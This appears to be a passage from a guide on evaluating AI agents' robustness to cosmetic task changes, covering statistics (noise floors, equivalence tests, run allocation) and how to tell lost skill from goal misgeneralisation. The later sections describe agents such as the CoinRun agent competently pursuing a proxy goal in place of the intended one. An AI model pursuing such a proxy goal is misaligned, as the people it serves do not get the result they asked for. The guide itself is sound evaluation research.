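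This search assumes that once the agent starts failing, it fails at every stronger level. If it doesn't, the search may find one level where failures start and miss others. For example, an agent could pass at steps 8 and 16 but fail at step 12, where the background happens to match the grey of the buttons, and the search would never test step 12.

To reduce the risk, the tester can try a few randomly chosen steps below the last pass and above the first failure. If the agent fails at any of the lower steps or passes at any of the higher ones, the tester should test the whole range and report where the agent failed, instead of a single breaking point. If the reversals are small, the tester should do more runs before concluding anything.

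Each kind of change also needs its own search. In Golsefid's tests, GPT-4o-mini fell below 80% of its baseline at level 1 when the problem contained irrelevant sentences and at level 3 when it contained extra background material. It never did under paraphrasing, typing errors or new formatting. Averaging across kinds can hide these differences or create an apparent break. The average accuracy of o4-mini fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5, but that level included questions with impossible premises, which the model was supposed to refuse. One family of Golsefid's tests consisted entirely of unanswerable questions, and its five levels were five types of question with no order of strength.

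### Keeping every level cosmetic

The task should determine the top of each scale, regardless of what the agent can handle. For the order page, the scale ends at the darkest background on which the text and the status dot still pass a contrast check. For a tool name, the limit might be a synonym that a reader can still match to the description. If levels past that limit are also of interest, the tester can put them in a separate structural test.

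Perturbations that pass the audit at one level can still fail it at another, particularly when each level is a new set of edits. Xiao and colleagues checked individually that each of their 268 settings took effect, was physically possible, and left the instruction, goal, required skill and success criteria unchanged. These checks allow settings that hide part of the image, so an invariance test also has to check that the agent still receives the same information.

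A program that alters text can be written to leave essential content unchanged. When Wan and Wang's program added typing errors, it never altered question words, quantities, directions, negations, anything containing a digit, or any word shorter than four characters. Two people then read 300 altered questions, covering every kind of text change at every level, and found the meaning intact in all of them.

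Combinations need their own audit, because two changes that each preserve the task can alter it when applied together. Suppose one variant renames `reserve` to `hold`, and another changes the request from "Confirm order 4417 without delay" to "Confirm order 4417. Do not put it on hold." Either change works alone. Together, they seem to forbid the tool the agent must use before it can confirm the order, and a careful agent might stop and ask. The tester could rename the tool `set_aside` instead and audit the pair again.

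## Telling a real break from chance and from lost skill

An agent may succeed on one audited variant and fail on another by chance. Before treating any failure as a break, a tester has to measure the noise floor, which is how often the agent's result differs between repeated runs of the unchanged task.

Suppose the order-filling agent confirms the order in 80% of runs. In two independent runs, the chance that only the first succeeds is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance that only the second succeeds is also 0.16, so the results differ in 32% of pairs. If a tester runs the original once and a renamed version once on many tasks like this, the results will differ on about 32% of the tasks even if the new names have no effect.

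A real effect may barely change the flip rate. If renaming lowers the success rate to 70%, the flip rate rises only to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. If renaming raises success to 90%, the flip rate falls to 26%, which is below the noise floor. A tester should therefore count losses and gains separately.

The average success rate doesn't determine the noise floor. An agent that always solves the same four tasks out of five also succeeds 80% of the time, but it never disagrees with itself. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If the average success rate is μ, two runs disagree on this share of tasks:

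2 × (1 − ICC) × μ(1 − μ).

In their example, two agents both score 73%, but one has an ICC of 0.66 and the other 0.30. By this formula, two runs of the same task would differ in outcome on about 13% of tasks for the first agent and about 28% for the second.

Real agents' results can vary a lot between runs of the same configuration. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs for each of 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so 37.4% had mixed results.

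Half of these configurations had a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. The variation remained because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a word. Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens in two runs, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run then searched a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

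Small samples can reverse a comparison. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent program and model 52 times each on the same task, improving code that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their scoring scale, larger than the 0.0095 spread among the six averages. When they compared three runs of one combination with three of another, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

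### How to spread runs over variants

A cosmetic change alters the agent's input, so it can make even a perfectly repeatable agent act differently. One harmless rewording might turn a success into a failure, and another might do the reverse. To estimate the average effect of rewording, a tester therefore needs several variants and must decide how many times to run each.

Mahmud and colleagues worked out the answer for their study of rewritten code. Suppose the tester can afford R runs and spends K of them on each variant, which allows N = R/K variants. Each variant V has its own success probability, p. Two quantities then matter:

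- σ², the variance of p from one variant to another
- ν, the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single run on a given variant

Averaging K runs on one variant reduces only the randomness of the agent, so the variance of that average is σ² + ν/K. Averaging over N independently drawn variants divides this by N. Substituting N = R/K gives

variance of the mean = (σ² + ν/K) / N = (Kσ² + ν) / R.

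The agent's randomness contributes ν/R however the tester divides the runs. The differences between variants contribute Kσ²/R, which is smallest when K is 1. Using one run per variant doesn't bias the estimate, because a single run has the right expected value.

Take 20 runs, with a variance of 0.04 between variants and 0.16 within them.

| Runs per variant | Variants | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
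|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | (0.04 + 0.16) / 20 = 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4 | (0.20 + 0.16) / 20 = 0.018 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1 | (0.80 + 0.16) / 20 = 0.048 | 0.22 |

Twenty runs, five on each of four variants, are about as informative as 11 runs on 11 different variants. The formula assumes that the variants are random draws from one population, so in a graded battery it applies within a cell, such as all the level 2 rewordings, but not across levels, because the tester chose those deliberately.

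For the same reason, running more tasks is preferable to repeating each task more often. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a case in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between repeated runs of one task. With 400 runs, trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying ten tasks 40 times each.

Repeated runs on the same variant are still necessary to distinguish an agent that passes every variant 72% of the time from one that always passes 72% of the variants and always fails the rest. With a single run per variant, the two look the same, but the second has specific weaknesses that the tester could find and study. Repeats are also the only way to gain precision when there are few sensible variants to try, as with synonyms for a three-word tool list.

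A tester also needs to repeat a particular variant in fresh runs before blaming it, because some variants will have failed by chance.

Evaluators also have to choose whether to draw a conclusion about only the tasks in the test or about other tasks like them. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. Mahmud and colleagues' error margins cover chance variation on their 54 software issues, so they don't indicate how much the results would change with a different set of issues.

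### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

Suppose the agent passes 16 of 20 runs on the original and 13 of 20 on variants. The drop of 15 percentage points isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 12 points to a loss of about 42, so the results are compatible with both no effect and a severe one. The non-significant results that Arghal and colleagues reported for rotated mazes have the same limitation, because the study didn't specify how large a difference would count as negligible.

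An equivalence test requires the tester to set that limit, called the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of five points, the tester uses one test to rule out a loss of five points or more and the other to rule out a gain of that size. If both succeed, the tester can conclude that the success rates differ by less than five points. For a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

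The margin should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and the tester has to choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise, a tester who finds a loss of four points can declare a margin of five. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how scaffolds affect measured safety, used two points on the grounds that a smaller difference was unlikely to affect a decision to deploy a model. One scaffold had an effect that was statistically significant but within the margin, which shows that a difference can be real and still too small to matter.

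Equivalence within a narrow margin takes many runs. For two conditions with the same success rate p and a margin m, the number of independent runs needed in each condition is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × p(1 − p) / m².

The 1.645 sets the error rate at 5%. The 1.282 sets the test's power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true rates are equal. With an 80% success rate and a five-point margin, the required number of runs is 2 × 8.56 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,100 per condition. With only 20 runs per condition, the 90% interval would extend about 21 points either way, so even identical scores couldn't demonstrate equivalence.

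Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, which are designed for planning clinical trials, use this method. Penn State's course page *Sample Size and Power* warns that assuming no true difference is optimistic. If the agent really does two points worse on the variant, the true loss is only three points from the margin, and the number of runs needed rises to about 2,300 per condition.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses a common shortcut, replacing 1.282 with 0.842, which would reduce the requirement to about 790 runs. This gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of success separately, but when the true rates are equal, both succeed only about 60% of the time. A tester who wants both to succeed 80% of the time should use 1.282.

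### Comparing results task by task

Pairing can reduce the number of runs. The tester runs both the original and the variant of each task. If the two results differ on a share d of the tasks, the tester needs 8.56 × d / m² pairs.

Singh compared language models with compressed versions of themselves across 1,707 combinations of model and task set, and the typical share of differing answers, d, was 12%. With a five-point margin, that would require about 410 pairs. But if every task has the same 80% chance of success, d is 32%, and the requirement rises back to 1,100 pairs. Pairing saves runs only when some tasks are consistently easier than others, so it helps little when an agent is inconsistent on most tasks.

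Like the fidelity measure described earlier, pairing reveals changes that averages hide. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.58 points in score, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for paired results, uses only the tasks whose results differ. Its statistic is (|losses − gains| − 1)² / (losses + gains), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The Blocksworld experiment with complete renaming produced a net loss of 11 tasks out of 40. If the model lost 11 tasks and gained none, the statistic is 100/11 = 9.1, which is significant. If it lost 24 and gained 13, the statistic is 100/37 = 2.7, and chance could reasonably explain the net loss.

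### Testing many variants at once

The order battery from the previous section has five kinds of change at three levels, or 15 altered cells. If none of the changes has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses Holm's method to correct for this. With 15 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/15, the next smallest below 0.05/14, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that fails.

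Mahmud and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 432 combinations of software issue and agent configuration, with 20 runs on the original and 20 on variants. Only changes of about 25 points or more could be distinguished from zero, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 14 combinations. Chance alone could produce as many as 22, so a modest effect on a single issue is weak evidence. The averages across issues are stronger evidence, because six of the 16 configurations had a significant average drop and chance would produce about one.

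A tester who wants to show equivalence in every cell has the opposite problem. All 15 tests have to succeed, so the risk of a false claim doesn't grow with the number of tests, but the risk of failing to show equivalence does. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, all 15 will succeed only about 3.5% of the time, even for a perfectly invariant agent. The tester should plan for much higher power in each cell or claim equivalence only for the average.

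### Measuring effort

An agent can keep the same success rate but need more steps to do so, for example when it calls a tool by its old name and has to recover. The tester should therefore apply the same statistics to steps, tokens, cost and rejected calls as to success, including a noise floor from repeated runs of the original.

No single measure of effort is enough. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 in the mini-SWE agent scaffold took 19.8% fewer steps on rewritten code than on the original, but it wrote more than twice as much per step, and the cost rose by 4.0%. Step count alone would make the rewritten code look easier to work on.

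Mahmud and colleagues report effort both for all runs and for successful runs only. Failed runs can inflate the average, since a failing agent may continue until it reaches its limit. But excluding them can make a variant look easier than it is, because the runs that would have taken the most effort are the most likely to fail.

The order of an agent's actions can change as well. Rabanser and colleagues measure the distance between two action sequences by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. If the agent calls lookup, reserve and confirm in one run and adds a second lookup in another, the distance is 1/4. The tester must translate the names before comparing a run on the original version with a run on a renamed one.

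### Lost skill or a different goal

Once a tester has ruled out chance and structural leaks, a drop in success may mean that the agent can no longer do the task, or that it is competently doing something else.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the video game CoinRun to distinguish capability failures from goal misgeneralisation. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it keeps its skills but earns little reward because its behaviour serves a different goal. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin kept running to the end of the level after the researchers moved the coin.

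Success rates alone can hide that an agent isn't pursuing the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and found that the agent still got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its way. The difference is too large to be chance over so many levels, but the researchers think it came from the agent avoiding monsters and lava. Recordings showed the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

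A tester should therefore include a baseline that ignores the goal. In the earlier test with two orders on the page, an agent that always confirms the same order will be right half the time if the customer asks for each equally often.

Further experiments tested whether the CoinRun agent had learned to head for the wall at the end, where the coin had always been, or simply to move right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which favours moving right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so even one agent may not have a single goal.

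In a second game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The language model that picked up a key in a maze with no door behaved similarly, but here the researchers controlled the training and could trace the habit to it.

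The same paper offers a formal test, which calculates whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing a goal or if it is following a fixed set of responses. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. An agent that reached the correct square also scored 0.9999, so the test can identify pursuit of a goal, but showing that the goal is wrong also requires the reward. The test also requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, which is rarely feasible outside small environments.

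A mistaken belief is another possible explanation. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent in a maze may miss the goal while acting sensibly on a wrong idea of where the walls are. They used the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of the maze and found that its actions were broadly consistent with that map. If an agent's internals are inaccessible, testers can ask it to describe the screen or list the tools before it acts. This check is weaker because the agent's description may not match what guides its actions.

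### When a variant can separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains which situations can reveal a wrong goal. It considers an intended goal and a proxy, another goal that usually calls for the same behaviour, and calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every best policy for the proxy is also a best policy for the intended goal. A CoinRun level with the coin at the far right is an example. Training there gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin, and for the same reason, testing there provides no evidence about which goal it learned.

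Repainting such a level is an exact isomorphism that preserves every route and result, so it can only separate goals that depend on appearance. In one maze experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour evidently mattered more to it than shape.

More varied training can help if it includes levels where pursuing the proxy doesn't achieve the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find them everywhere. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if levels that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, an agent can always pursue the proxy and still get close to the best possible training score.

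One proposal is to choose training levels that maximise regret, the difference between the agent's return and the best possible return. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is off its path, so training concentrates on those levels. In theory, this prevents the agent from learning the wrong goal. In the proposal's experiments, it made agents more robust, though some still learned the wrong goal.

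### What different breaks suggest

The first section described two agents that both fill every order, one by pursuing success in general and the other by following routines triggered by familiar cues. The table shows which kind of agent each pattern of results supports, once the tester has ruled out chance and structural leaks.

| Pattern | What it favours | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Success survives many unrelated cosmetic changes, and the agent's actions change when the request does | General pursuit | Enough routines to cover all the changes |
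| After an error, the agent finds an unfamiliar route to the requested result | General pursuit | A learned routine for handling errors |
| The agent keeps calling an old tool name after learning the new one | Cue-triggered routine | Trouble keeping track of the new name |
| Moving one cue moves the behaviour with it | Cue-triggered routine | The cue carried real information |
| Success survives one cosmetic change | Fits both | The change missed the cue |
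| Success survives, but with more steps | Fits both | Any solver would need longer to read the variant |
| A control agent loses just as much | Fits both | The variant is harder in itself |
| The agent competently reaches the wrong result | Fits both | It misunderstood the request |

Either a goal or a set of habits could lead an agent to competently pursue the wrong result, because habits can be skilful. The CoinRun agent, which wasn't pursuing the coin, may have had something like a goal of reaching the right-hand side, or it may have had one habit of moving right and others for jumping over obstacles.

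A single pass is weak evidence of general pursuit, but passes on several varied changes are stronger evidence. Suppose a tester initially considers a general agent and a routine equally likely, and any one cosmetic change has a 30% chance of altering a cue that the routine depends on. For simplicity, suppose also that a general agent always passes and a routine fails whenever its cue changes. After one pass, the probability of general pursuit is 1 / (1 + 0.7), or 59%. After passes on five independent changes, it is 1 / (1 + 0.7⁵), or 86%. Passes on five similar synonyms for one tool name would raise it much less, since the synonyms would probably all alter the cue or all leave it unchanged.

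A structural change can add evidence that renaming alone can't. Suppose the customer's request now includes the item code, so the agent no longer needs `lookup`. The shortest solution is now to reserve and then confirm, and the best return rises from 0.81 to 0.9. An agent that works out what it needs can skip `lookup`. But an agent that still calls it may be following a routine or sensibly checking the customer's code.

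Renaming the tool in this version can help separate those explanations. If the agent makes the unnecessary call in 90% of runs when the tool is called `lookup` but in 10% when it is called `find`, the name probably triggers the call, because the reason to check the code is the same under both names. If the rate is 90% under both names, the agent may be checking the code, or something else, such as the order number, may be triggering the call. The tester could then state in both versions that the shop has already verified the code. An agent that was checking the code would have less reason to make the call, while one responding to the order number would probably still make it.
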